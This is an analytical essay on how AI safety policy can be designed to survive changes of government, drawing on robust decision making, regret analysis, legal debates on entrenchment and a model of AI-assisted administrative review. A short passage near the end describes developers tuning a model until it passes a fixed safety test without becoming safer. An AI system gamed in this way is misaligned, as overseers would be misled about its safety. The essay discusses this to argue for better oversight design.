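Trying to influence elections could make AI safety look like one party's project. If Democrats continue to win votes by attacking AI companies, a Republican who takes office in 2029 may try to undo their AI laws, much as Trump revoked Biden's order. Measure B would then last only until the next change of party, and its advantage over measure A would shrink. The campaign for measure B could also make Republicans who now support safety rules less willing to say so.

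Both networks tried to limit this risk by running a separate arm for each party. This is sensible, but it cannot ensure that the candidates they back in each party win. The Republican defeats may leave safety advocates with fewer allies in the party that still holds the White House.

The opposing argument is that a measure sometimes passes only because one party adopts it. The Affordable Care Act received no Republican votes on final passage in 2010, and it has survived in a weakened form. But millions of people got health insurance through that law, which gave them a direct reason to defend it. Few voters would notice if the government stopped testing AI models, so a testing law needs support from both parties more than the Affordable Care Act did.

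Some Republicans are still interested in the subject. Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing in September 2026, and Ted Budd defended the testing body's right to publish. Sledge describes the backlash against AI companies as bipartisan. Advocates could work with such politicians on a bill without spending money on their elections. Any bill that becomes law before 2029 will need either Trump's consent or the votes of many Republicans to override his veto, so a strategy that makes Republicans unwilling to cooperate would be especially harmful if the short forecasts are right.

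## How can political turnover be built into a robustness test?

Nobody knows who will govern the United States after January 2029, or what they will want from AI policy. A planner can still ask how a measure would do under several kinds of successor administration, and avoid measures that would fail badly under any kind that could easily take office. Policy analysts already have a method for this, robust decision making, which they developed for long-range problems such as environmental decline.

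### How robust decision making works

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), published by RAND, an American research organisation. They start with a promising plan and search for futures in which it fails. In a conventional analysis, analysts predict the future and then look for the best plan for that prediction.

They demonstrated this by asking what the world could do now to keep both economic growth and a healthy environment through the century. They used a simple computer model with 43 inputs to generate possible futures. They first tried policies that would speed up the fall in pollution per unit of output by a fixed amount, but all of these did badly in some futures. Emissions milestones worked better, and milestones that later decision-makers could relax failed in only a few exceptional futures. The researchers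 then asked how likely those futures would have to be for a rival policy to become the better choice.

The method sorts a problem into four groups. Here they are for a rule that AI companies must report serious incidents to the government:

| Group | Meaning | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Outside uncertainties | Things the planner cannot control that may decide whether the plan works | How fast AI advances; how often systems fail; what later governments want |
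| Policy levers | Actions the planner can take now | Which legal form to seek; which politicians to brief |
| Relationships | How uncertainties and levers combine to produce results | A hostile president can revoke an order alone, but needs Congress to repeal a statute |
| Measures of success | Standards for ranking the results | The share of serious incidents that officials hear about within three days |

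### Where a government's attitude belongs

Lempert and his co-authors treat the information, values and capabilities of future decision-makers as outside uncertainties. In their model, today's policymakers act first, and their successors act on their own priorities once environmental damage becomes visible. Those successors may protect people from the damage but let the environment decline, which an environmentalist today would call a failure. Similarly, a later government could read all the incident reports it receives but use them only to protect its own computers.

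But the RAND book also observes that successful long-term policymakers try to shape their successors' values, expectations and institutions, so a planner's levers may partly affect a government's attitude. The planner can still treat that attitude as an uncertainty by separating it from attempts to change it. For example, the next president's view of incident reporting is an uncertainty, briefing the likely candidates is a lever, and the chance that a briefing changes somebody's mind is a relationship.

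Suppose there is a 40% chance that the next president will support the reporting rule, and a good campaign would raise it to 45%. The campaign may well be worth running, but the rule still needs to work under a president who doesn't support it, which would remain 55% likely. A planner who lists "a supportive government" as a lever has assumed that the campaign will produce one.

The sorting also depends on who is planning. A president choosing between an executive order and a bill knows their own attitude and has to guess only the successor's, while a think tank has to guess both.

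### Setting up the test

The planner first needs a short list of political states, defined by attitude and capacity rather than party. Attitude can be supportive, indifferent or hostile. Capacity means the staff, money and legal power to do the work. An indifferent government may leave a well-staffed office alone to go on reading reports. A supportive government that has lost its specialists may receive the same reports and not understand them.

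In 2026, Trump came to support testing new models but still opposed making the tests compulsory, so party labels would have misled anyone who used them. The planner should therefore record a government's attitude to each thing the measure has to do, because a single score for "AI safety" would hide such differences.

The next step is to list what the measure needs from government. Incident reporting, for example, needs a legal duty to report, an office to receive the reports, people who can interpret them, a credible penalty for not reporting, and someone with the power to act on the problems reported. It can continue for a while without some of these. If the penalty is removed, careful companies may keep reporting out of habit, but careless ones probably won't.

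The most useful question to ask next is how an unwilling successor would end the policy, and what they would lose by doing so. Turner and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, suggest testing a proposal by writing a concrete story in which it makes the world better, then checking whether everyone in the story is following their own incentives. They tried this on their own plan for the United States and China to pause AI development together. They found that a robust agreement would need ways of checking compliance that mostly did not exist yet, so they added an earlier crash programme to develop them. Their sample "what if" questions cover harder alignment, a chief executive who wants to be a dictator, and longer timelines. None covers a change of government, but the technique suits that case well.

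In a story about the successor's first hundred days, an official who disliked incident reporting would probably start with something easier than a repeal bill, which takes months and many votes. The official could leave the director's post empty, decide that hardly any incident counts as "serious", or, with almost no effort, stop answering companies' emails. The planner should look for the easiest way to undermine reporting and try to make it harder. For instance, if companies also had to publish a summary of each report, a neglectful office could not keep the incidents out of sight.

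### One duty in three legal forms

Suppose a planner could get the reporting duty as an executive order, a federal statute or a state law. The scores below are invented and show, from 0 to 10, how much good each form would do under the next president.

| | Supportive successor | Indifferent successor | Hostile successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Federal statute | 6 | 5 | 3 |
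| State law | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The order does best under a supportive president because officials can write it without bargaining with Congress, but a hostile president revokes it. The statute contains compromises, but a hostile president can only neglect it, not revoke it. The state law covers fewer companies and gives the reports to people without access to federal intelligence. However, state officials can enforce it whatever the federal government's position, unless a court or Congress stops them.

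A cautious planner might pick the form with the best worst case. That is the state law, which never scores below 4.

Another approach is to minimise regret, the difference between what a choice yields in a given future and what the best choice for that future would have yielded:

regret = best score in the column − score of the chosen form

| | Supportive | Indifferent | Hostile | Largest regret |
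|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 8 − 8 = 0 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 |
| Federal statute | 8 − 6 = 2 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 |
| State law | 8 − 5 = 3 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 3 |

The statute has the smallest maximum regret. Lempert and his co-authors also describe relative regret, which divides each regret by the best score available in that future. Missing the best result by $100 matters more if the best was $200 than if it was $1,000,000. Here the largest relative regrets are 100% for the order, 25% for the statute and 38% for the state law, so the ranking does not change.

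A planner who is willing to put odds on the next president can instead compare averages. With an 80% chance of a supportive successor and 10% for each of the others:

- Executive order: (0.8 × 8) + (0.1 × 3) + (0.1 × 0) = 6.7
- Federal statute: (0.8 × 6) + (0.1 × 5) + (0.1 × 3) = 5.6
- State law: (0.8 × 5) + (0.1 × 5) + (0.1 × 4) = 4.9

The order now comes out best. Three sensible rules give three different best forms for the same nine numbers, so the planner has to decide how much to trust the odds and how bad it would be if they were wrong.

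It helps to work out the probability at which the better choice changes. If an indifferent and a hostile successor are equally likely, the order beats the statute on average only when the chance of a supportive successor is above about 56%. Colleagues who cannot agree on an exact probability may find it easier to agree on whether it is above 56%.

The table assumes that Congress will pass the statute. If the chance is only 20%, and a failed bill scores zero, the statute's expected scores fall to 1.2, 1.0 and 0.6. Its average under the 80-10-10 odds drops from 5.6 to about 1.1. Its largest regret rises from 2 to 8 − 1.2 = 6.8, moving it from best of the three to worst on that measure. The state law now has the smallest maximum regret, and the statute would need an 83% chance of enactment to match it. This comparison is slightly unfair to the statute, because the other two options also have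 to be adopted.

The planner can sometimes pursue both options. An order now and a state law later would score at least 8, 5 and 4 across the columns, provided neither weakened the other. The main limits on doing both are usually staff time and political favours.

Testing a goal against political turnover matters only if the next president will affect the outcome. Someone who expects the dangerous period to begin and end before January 2029 can ignore later presidents and take whatever this government will grant. Lempert, Popper and Bankes accept that robustness is the wrong standard for people who care mostly about seizing a rare opportunity.

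### Warning signs and fallback plans

The planner can also change course later. The RAND book borrows a scheme called Assumption-Based Planning, which combines actions to influence the future, actions to limit the damage if the future turns out badly, and signposts, which are observations that indicate when to change the mix of actions. For incident reporting, briefing both parties would be an attempt to influence the future, and arranging for a state office to receive copies of the reports would limit the damage.

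Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed a related approach in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) and applied it to water management in the Dutch part of the Rhine delta. They work out the conditions under which each action would stop meeting its goals, then draw something like a metro map, with actions as lines and transfer stations where planners can switch between them. A cheap first action may be a poor choice if it leads to one that planners can't switch away from later.

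On such a map, the line for an executive order could end at the next inauguration. A planner would need to know how much time each warning leaves:

| Warning sign | Time left to act | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| A leading candidate promises to revoke the order | Several months or more | Seek a state version; look for a bill that Congress has to pass anyway |
| That candidate wins in November 2028 | 74 days | Publish the reporting forms and methods; help key staff find posts where they can continue |
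| The office stops replying to reports | None; the harm has begun | Ask companies to share reports with each other and with allied governments |
| A serious accident makes ministers ask for ideas | Perhaps weeks | Hand over a draft that is already finished |

If a fallback takes a year, an election result comes far too late to trigger it. Political warnings are also less reliable than those in water management, where engineers can watch the sea rise over decades. Trump replaced one planned order on testing AI models with a milder one in 12 days, and only work done beforehand could have helped in that time.

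Lempert and his co-authors warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be flexible to put off a hard choice. Flexibility is also politically risky, because a review clause that lets a friendly government improve a rule also gives a hostile one a chance to gut it. It is safer to specify in advance what will trigger a response, what the response will be and who will decide.

Some fallbacks are for a government that is not interested. Jess Whittlestone, an adviser to the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, describes three ways of working in that situation in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*.

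One approach is to raise the government's interest, either by giving decision-makers better arguments or by making voters more concerned so that they put pressure on the government. This assumes a planner can change the government's attitude. It is hard to tell how well this has worked, because ministers who change their minds seldom credit the people who lobbied them.

Another approach is to take the government's attitude as given and find policies that reduce AI risks while serving something it already wants. Whittlestone's examples are AI tools that help develop vaccines, government teams that track what AI can do, and preparation for crises such as AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure. She insists that the second benefit be real and warns against promoting safety policies under false pretences. The American testing body survived in a similar way, though it lost the work that the new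 government did not want.

Whittlestone's last suggestion is to draft rules that nobody will pass today, so that they are ready when interest returns. She thought a startling new capability or a prominent failure might revive that interest. Both arrived in 2026, when officials had little time to develop anything new. Few organisations can do all three kinds of work, so she recommends that groups with similar aims divide it between them.

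### How climate modellers brought politics in

Climate researchers faced the same gap years earlier. Their main tools for comparing policies are integrated assessment models, which combine climate science with economics. A user can enter a carbon tax and see the projected effect on emissions, but the models leave out whether a government could keep the tax in place. In France, a planned fuel tax increase helped set off large protests in 2018, and the government dropped the increase.

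Peng, Iyer and colleagues (2021), in *Climate policy models need to get real about people*, listed eight insights from political economy that modellers could feasibly use. For example, a government's choice between subsidising clean technology and taxing polluters can depend on which interest groups mobilise, and investors who fear sudden policy changes may refuse to finance clean energy. The group also scored possible reforms to the models by usefulness and ease of building. They rated adding the age of existing power plants as easy, but the effect of good or bad government was among the hardest to represent, which is a problem for anyone who wants to model turnover. They also cautioned that a large change to a model can make it harder to see what is driving the results, so a reform is worthwhile only if it helps someone make a decision.

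A RAND team that included Lempert and Popper had already studied a narrower question in *An Evolutionary Model of Industry Transformation and the Political Sustainability of Emission Control Policies* (2013), which considers lawmakers who get one brief chance to set a carbon policy and then lose control of it. Firms in the model decide whether to invest in cleaner technology, and they lobby for a higher or lower carbon price depending on which would help them. A policy that benefits enough firms early on may therefore survive after the lawmakers who set it have lost control of it. The volume describes the model but leaves the comparison of policies to later work.

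Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, went further by having the model generate climate policy. People influence each other's opinions, opinion puts pressure on politicians, and new policies change opinion in turn. One setting, "status quo bias", controls how large a majority is needed to change policy. The researchers ran the model 100,000 times with different settings and sorted the results into five groups, whose average warming by the end of the century ranged from 1.8 °C to 3.6 °C. The most common group, with 48% of the runs, averaged 2.3 °C. The two groups in which policy came decades late together made up just over 5% of the runs.

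The responsiveness of political institutions was among the factors that best explained the differences, along with public perceptions and the cost of clean technology. Frances Moore, the lead author, says in UC Davis' *How Politics, Society and Tech Shape the Path of Climate Change* that small changes in that responsiveness can sometimes "drastically change the emissions trajectory".

The model built by Moore and colleagues was a partial success. They compared it with public opinion and carbon prices in nine rich countries from 2013 to 2020, and learned more about how opinions spread than about how politics turns opinion into policy. Each run also keeps the political settings fixed until 2100. In the model, policy follows public opinion on climate, so no government can win an election on inflation and then scrap a carbon price as a side effect. The researchers acknowledge that institutions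 could change over time and that they did not explore this. Their model supports the view that politics matters a great deal, but it could not have been used to predict how a particular law would fare after a particular election.

AI planners have only about three years of policy to learn from, so a model of this kind would rest mostly on guesses. They would do better to borrow the questions behind it and ask who will gain from a measure once its authors have left, and whether adding a political factor would change anyone's decision.

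### Would the test have worked in 2023?

A planner running the test in November 2023, just after Biden signed his executive order on AI and the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute, would have known that the next presidential election was a year away and likely to be close. Trump led the Republican field. New presidents often revoked their predecessors' orders within weeks, and neither the institute nor the companies' promises rested on a statute.

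| Goal | Cheapest way to end it | What the test would probably have shown | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | The commerce secretary closes or starves it | Worth little under a hostile successor | Kept testing under new names, with less independence |
| Reporting of large training runs | The president revokes the order | Worth nothing under a hostile successor | Ended on the first day |
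| Voluntary commitments | The White House stops mentioning them | Nobody cancels them, and companies drift | Much as expected, until a new accord in 2026 |

The test works best on the reporting duty, and it would also have given the planner a deadline. A permanent rule had to be final by about the beginning of August 2024, nine months after Biden signed the order, to be safe from the fast-track procedure that a new Congress can use to overturn recent rules. Agencies usually take about a year to finish a rule, so even a prompt start would probably have left this one exposed. The planner might have concluded in 2023 that some of the effort should be directed at state governments. In July 2024, Republicans promised in their platform to repeal the order, which was a clear warning sign. The Commerce Department proposed its permanent rule two months later.

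The test's prediction for the institute would have been too pessimistic. A planner could have avoided the mistake by asking what a president hostile to AI regulation would think of testing whether models can help with biological weapons. The information was available, but the right question is much easier to see in hindsight. The test would have predicted the drift in the voluntary commitments but not their revival. A planner who assumed that a hostile government stays hostile would have had no reason to prepare for an accord.

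Predictions published at the time are better evidence, because nobody can adjust them afterwards. Evenett, Fritz and Giardini (2025), in *Tough on the outside, soft on the inside*, made several on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. They thought it likely that federal oversight of AI safety would wind down and that states would fill the gap. Differing state laws would then push businesses and Republican leaders in Congress towards a single federal standard. They also expected Trump to maintain or tighten the limits on China's access to advanced AI.

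They were right about the states and about the pressure for a federal standard, although Congress has not passed one. They got the general direction on China right but did not predict the loosening of some chip exports in January 2026. Their prediction about federal oversight held for roughly a year, until the administration became interested in testing. They also suggested that executive action might shape American AI policy less than states, businesses and geopolitics would. That suggestion looks weaker after a year in which the Commerce Department used letters to impose export controls on named AI models.

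In December 2024, the Effective Institutions Project, a group that studies how powerful institutions make decisions, wrote a best and a worst plausible case for AI policy under Trump and placed its forecast between them, at 6 out of 10. The best case included a surviving AI Safety Institute or equivalent, funded by Congress, and government audits of leading models before release. In the worst case, the administration raced China to build the most powerful AI and gave the public no protection from misuse or loss of control.

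The forecast of 6 is hard to judge because the best case combines at least seven separate outcomes. The testing body survived and got some money from Congress. But the administration refused to sign the Paris summit statement and backed a lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The best case ruled out, or nearly ruled out, both actions. A planner should score each outcome separately so that someone can check it later. The project's most useful judgement was the general one that the administration would be unusually changeable, open to outside ideas and quick to reverse its decisions, and that any influence on it might not last.

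Hindsight affects the back-test and is hard to remove. The advice to separate attitudes to testing from attitudes to compulsion comes from watching what happened in 2025 and 2026. The evidence listed for the imaginary planner was also chosen with hindsight, and in 2023 it would have been mixed in with many other facts that turned out not to matter. A fairer test would use measures whose fate nobody knows yet. A planner could write down predictions today about how California's SB 53 will fare under the state's next governor, or whether federal model testing will still exist at the end of 2029, and later compare them with what happens.

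### Objections to the test

Invented scores can look like measurements once they are in a table. A small change in one score can also alter the choice. If the order scored 10 under a supportive president instead of 8, the statute's largest regret would double to 4 and tie with the order's. Lempert and his co-authors use the statistician Leonard Savage's work on regret, and they list other weaknesses he found in the rule. The rule can give too much influence to a disastrous but very unlikely future. In a group, people can manipulate the result by lying about how much weight they give each future.

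These are good reasons to distrust a single winner, but not to reject the whole exercise. The planner can vary the scores and report which choices still do well. People with different values can also fill in the table separately. The RAND team ranked its environmental futures by four standards, which differed in whether they counted poorer countries and whether they counted damage to nature. A company and a safety campaigner would score incident reporting differently, and it helps to know whether they would still choose the same legal form. Leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the guesswork, because a planner whose plan never mentions the next government is in effect assuming that it will certainly be supportive.

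The number of combinations is a practical worry. Three attitudes and two levels of capacity give each government six possible political states, so a measure that depends on three governments has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, before counting differences in technology. Planners don't need to write a story for each one. In robust decision making, they search for the futures in which a plan fails, and they can do this by hand if they have no computer model. If an incident-sharing agreement between Washington, London and Brussels fails whenever Washington is hostile, the attitudes of the other two hardly matter in those cases, so one story about a hostile Washington covers 72 of the 216 combinations.

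Officials must not appear to predict or favour an election result. Defining the states by ministers' attitudes helps, since "a minister who would rather spend the money elsewhere" could belong to any party. Using regret to compare options also helps, because it can be calculated without estimating how likely each state is. Officials could publish the scores for each kind of minister and let outside analysts add the probabilities.

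A careful account of how an unwilling minister could quietly end a programme also provides instructions for doing so. Ministers in office may resent it, and their opponents may find it useful. Officials could keep that part of the analysis internal, though it may leak or become public under freedom of information law. A think tank or a legislature's research service would be freer to do it, but would know less about which posts and budget lines the programme depends on.

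## Should an AI governance measure always be built to outlast its government?

A planner who tests measures against a hostile successor government will tend to prefer the ones that are hardest to undo. But the new government may have won an election by promising to undo them, and it may be right to do so. Legal scholars call attempts to make later change harder "entrenchment" and have argued about it for decades.

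### Why bind a later government?

American lawyers mostly accept that one legislature cannot bind the next. Posner and Vermeule (2002) argued in *Legislative Entrenchment* that lawyers should drop this rule. One of their main reasons is that people will offer a government better terms if its promises last. For example, a lender may accept a lower interest rate if later governments would need a supermajority vote to refuse to repay the debt.

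AI policy depends on similar bargains. A company is more likely to show officials the flaws in an unreleased model if it trusts the next administration to keep them secret. If two countries agree to slow down AI development, each takes the risk that the other could speed up again after an election. Durability also matters because some of the dangers could arrive decades from now, and a rule against them is of little use if it lapses a year too early.

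The critics' main argument is that voters are entitled to change policy, so a past majority should not overrule a present one. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, summarise two further objections. The first is that later legislatures usually know more than earlier ones. This matters a great deal in AI, where the threshold of 10²⁶ operations was going out of date within two years. The second is that an extreme or badly motivated majority could do more lasting damage if it could entrench its laws, as Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) argued in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, their reply to Posner and Vermeule.

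If Congress could lock in a testing law, it could also lock in a ban on state AI laws, like the ten-year ban the House passed in 2025. If the Senate had agreed to that ban and Congress had been able to lock it in, no Congress before 2035 could have lifted it by an ordinary vote.

### Impossible to repeal, costly to repeal, or worth keeping

Posner and Vermeule use the example of a law with one clause that bans bicycles from a park and a second that requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A later majority could repeal the second clause first, unless the two-thirds requirement also covered that clause. Even then, the majority could order the park police to ignore cyclists. Posner and Vermeule think this is an ordinary problem of interpretation, since courts already have to spot disguised evasions of tax law. Non-enforcement is a bigger problem for an AI rule that only a federal department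 can enforce, as Trump's refusal to enforce the TikTok ban showed.

Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, calls the dispute over unrepealable laws close to an "academic parlor game". The Constitution lets each house of Congress set its own procedures, so if a later Congress ignored the clause requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal and declared its new law valid, it would be valid.

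Britain tried a milder constraint in 2011, when Parliament passed a law that generally required two-thirds of MPs to agree to an early election. When Boris Johnson could not get two-thirds in 2019, Parliament set an election date by passing a short law, which needed only a simple majority. His party blamed the 2011 law for paralysis in its manifesto and promised to scrap it, which Parliament did in 2022.

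Doran finds it more useful to study "soft" entrenchment, which makes change harder without forbidding it. In 2011 Congress capped much of federal spending for ten years, with automatic cuts if a later Congress exceeded the caps. Each of the next three Congresses relaxed the caps. Each had to pass a bill to do so, but that was a small obstacle when both parties wanted to spend more.

A measure can also last because people still want it. Levinson and Sachs don't count this as entrenchment, since nobody thinks the law against murder survives by blocking what the majority wants. Social Security, the American public pension, is harder to classify. Franklin Roosevelt designed it so that no later politician could scrap it, and it created a powerful group of defenders. But it may have survived simply because most people still want financial security in old age.

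Levinson and Sachs's discussion suggests a useful test: whether a majority today would pass the measure again. If so, its survival does not override what voters want. If not, something else is protecting it, perhaps an interest group that the measure created. They note that such protection can block a majority as effectively as a two-thirds voting rule, although courts generally object only to the voting rule.

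Legal scholars William Eskridge and John Ferejohn use the term "superstatutes" for laws that win a deeper kind of acceptance, and they trace these laws to successful social movements. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines this idea. AI safety laws don't yet have a movement of that size behind them.

### Peterson's model of inherited procedures

A durable procedure can also be useful to a bad successor. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models a government that uses AI in its own administrative decisions, such as which companies to investigate. The model has three stages:

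1. **Safeguards are already in place.** Earlier laws and budgets determine how many versions of a decision political leaders can submit for review, how separate the reviewers are from the people who carry out decisions, and how quickly courts or others can reverse a bad one.
2. **Institutions adopt AI procedures.** Under pressure to save money, they choose how many decisions to route through AI (*x*) and how far to standardise the review criteria (*s*). Handling more decisions requires more standardisation, because staff cannot examine every doubtful case.
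3. **A successor inherits the procedures.** The successor is autocratic with probability δ (delta) and democratic with probability 1 − δ.

The review either passes an action or flags it. Peterson calls the boundary between the two the "alignment surface", a term unrelated to aligning AI systems. An autocrat can break the rules openly and hope to get away with it, or look for harmful actions that the review will pass.

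Suppose a president wants to turn a regulator against political opponents. In a traditional agency, he would have to persuade many officers to read the rules selectively, and any of them could refuse or talk to a journalist. If an AI system reviews the cases against stable criteria, a few loyal officials can keep rewriting the justification until the system approves it, then reuse that wording.

The chance that an autocrat succeeds by either route is:

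*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀) × e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + η*xs*

*F*₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds, and e^(−μ) is the chance that the hidden search finds nothing useful. The search becomes more productive as *x* and *s* rise. Stronger safeguards reduce η and also μ₀, the risk that exists without any standardised system.

Peterson gives no real-world estimates, so the numbers below are invented. They are based on μ₀ = 0, η*x* = 0.5 and *F*₀ = 0.6 × e^(−3*s*).

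| Standardisation (*s*) | Open abuse succeeds | Hidden abuse succeeds | Either succeeds (*F*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 22% | 33% |
| 1 | 3% | 39% | 41% |

The first increases in standardisation reduce risk a lot because they create records that expose plain violations. Once those records exist, further standardisation deters little additional open abuse but still makes it easier for insiders to learn what passes. With these numbers, the risk is lowest at about *s* = 0.48. If the government doubles the number of decisions it routes through AI, the lowest-risk point falls to about 0.29. These are risks under an autocrat, so with δ = 10%, the overall risk falls from 6% to 3.3% as standardisation increases, then rises to 4.1%.

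Peterson also separates two changes that reforms often combine. In the model, better records, which help courts and legislators see what officials did, only reduce risk, while more uniform pass criteria, which help insiders predict the result, only increase it. A government that discovers the added risk later may not fully remove it, because rebuilding a system that many services depend on is expensive.

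The reversal depends on the model's assumptions. Clearer criteria could also shrink the grey area in which an autocrat searches, and Peterson accepts that this could weaken or remove the effect. Nobody has tested the model against data. One of its predictions is that, after a change of government, agencies with broader and more standardised AI review will take more actions that pass review but are publicly contested.

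The model covers only governments' own use of AI, so it does not apply directly to rules for AI developers, but the idea that people learn where the boundary is carries over fairly well. A company that can run a fixed safety test as often as it likes may adjust its AI system until it passes without making it any safer, and it can do this under any government. A bad-faith official could also use a precise pass mark to approve a favoured company's system and leave records that show nothing wrong.

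The effect of scale applies poorly to AI governance because only a few companies release leading AI models, so an official would have few chances to experiment and each decision would attract attention. Still, the theoretical model offers some support for keeping full records, changing the test questions regularly, and having one body test AI models while another decides what to do about the results.

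### Designs that leave room for correction

| Design | How it allows correction | A hostile successor's easiest move |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause with a review | Legislators must look at the law again or it expires | Do nothing and let it lapse |
| Threshold that officials can update | They can change the number without a new law | Raise it until it covers nobody |
| Authority split among bodies | One body can catch another's mistakes | Starve or take over the weakest one |
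| Support from both parties at adoption | Either party can propose repairs without looking like a saboteur | Repeal it anyway and face objections from its own members |

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Posner and Vermeule call it the mirror image of entrenchment. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications, has had one since 2008. The clause has no separate review requirement, but each deadline has forced Congress to debate the law. The 2024 renewal lasted two years and included several reforms, but not the warrant requirement privacy advocates wanted, according to Defense One (2026).

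In 2026 the deadline had a worse result. A three-year renewal with moderate reforms seemed possible until Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. According to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies then refused to renew the law. Many of them supported the law but objected to the appointment. The law lapsed for the first time on 12 June, as EPIC had expected in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

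The surveillance continued after the law lapsed because a court had already approved it for another year, until 17 March 2027. The Brennan Center, which wants stronger privacy rules, points out that Congress had planned for such a lapse. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that in November senior Democrats were trying to renew the law before the new Congress sat, while Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic, said he had never felt so close to real reform. A similar grace period in an AI testing law would at least keep the testers in their jobs while Congress debated renewal.

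Suppose a new AI rule has a 70% chance of proving useful and a 30% chance of proving harmful, and that Congress succeeds in renewing a useful rule, or repealing a harmful one, 40% of the time. Without a sunset clause, a useful rule always survives, and a harmful rule survives in 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of cases. With the clause, a harmful rule always ends, but a useful rule is lost in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases. The clause is then worthwhile only if a harmful rule does more than 42 ÷ 18 ≈ 2.3 times as much damage as a useful one does good. If the deadline makes Congress twice as likely to renew a useful rule, the loss falls to 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of cases, and the threshold falls to 14 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.8.

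The United States has tried an adjustable threshold for computing power before. In 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling computers faster than 2,000 million operations per second to countries such as China and Russia. The president could raise the limit after reporting to Congress and observing a waiting period. Clinton and George W. Bush raised it repeatedly, to 190,000 million by 2002, so the controls kept up with faster machines under both parties. But the GAO found that the White House had not properly justified the last increase. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and then wait before raising an AI threshold would give opponents time to object, though it would not stop a hostile official from raising it.

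Posner and Vermeule use the closing of US military bases as an example of politicians binding themselves. Members of Congress could agree that bases had to close while each fought to keep the one at home, so Congress split the authority to close them. From 1991, the defence secretary proposed a list, an independent commission revised it, and the president accepted or rejected it as a whole. Congress could stop the closures only by voting down the entire list. Five rounds between 1988 and 2005 closed more than 350 sites. But the arrangement did not oblige Congress to begin another round, and in the 2010s Congress refused the Pentagon's requests for one.

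The acid rain programme of 1990 had support from both parties. George H. W. Bush proposed it, and the law containing it passed the Senate by 89 votes to 10 and the House by 401 to 25. Power plants had to hold a tradable permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. Later rules and court decisions made the permit market largely irrelevant, but governments kept the goal of cutting emissions, and by 2020 the plants' emissions had fallen by more than 90%. A large bipartisan vote doesn't guarantee that a law will last, however. The 1988 Medicare expansion also passed with one, and Congress repealed most of it the next year.

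A law on reporting AI incidents could use different designs for different parts. The duty to report could have no expiry date, since a lapse would leave officials without the information they need to judge the rule. An agency could update the definition of a serious incident after publishing its reasons. A second body could receive copies of incident reports. Congress could require a public review every three years without making the law's survival depend on it.
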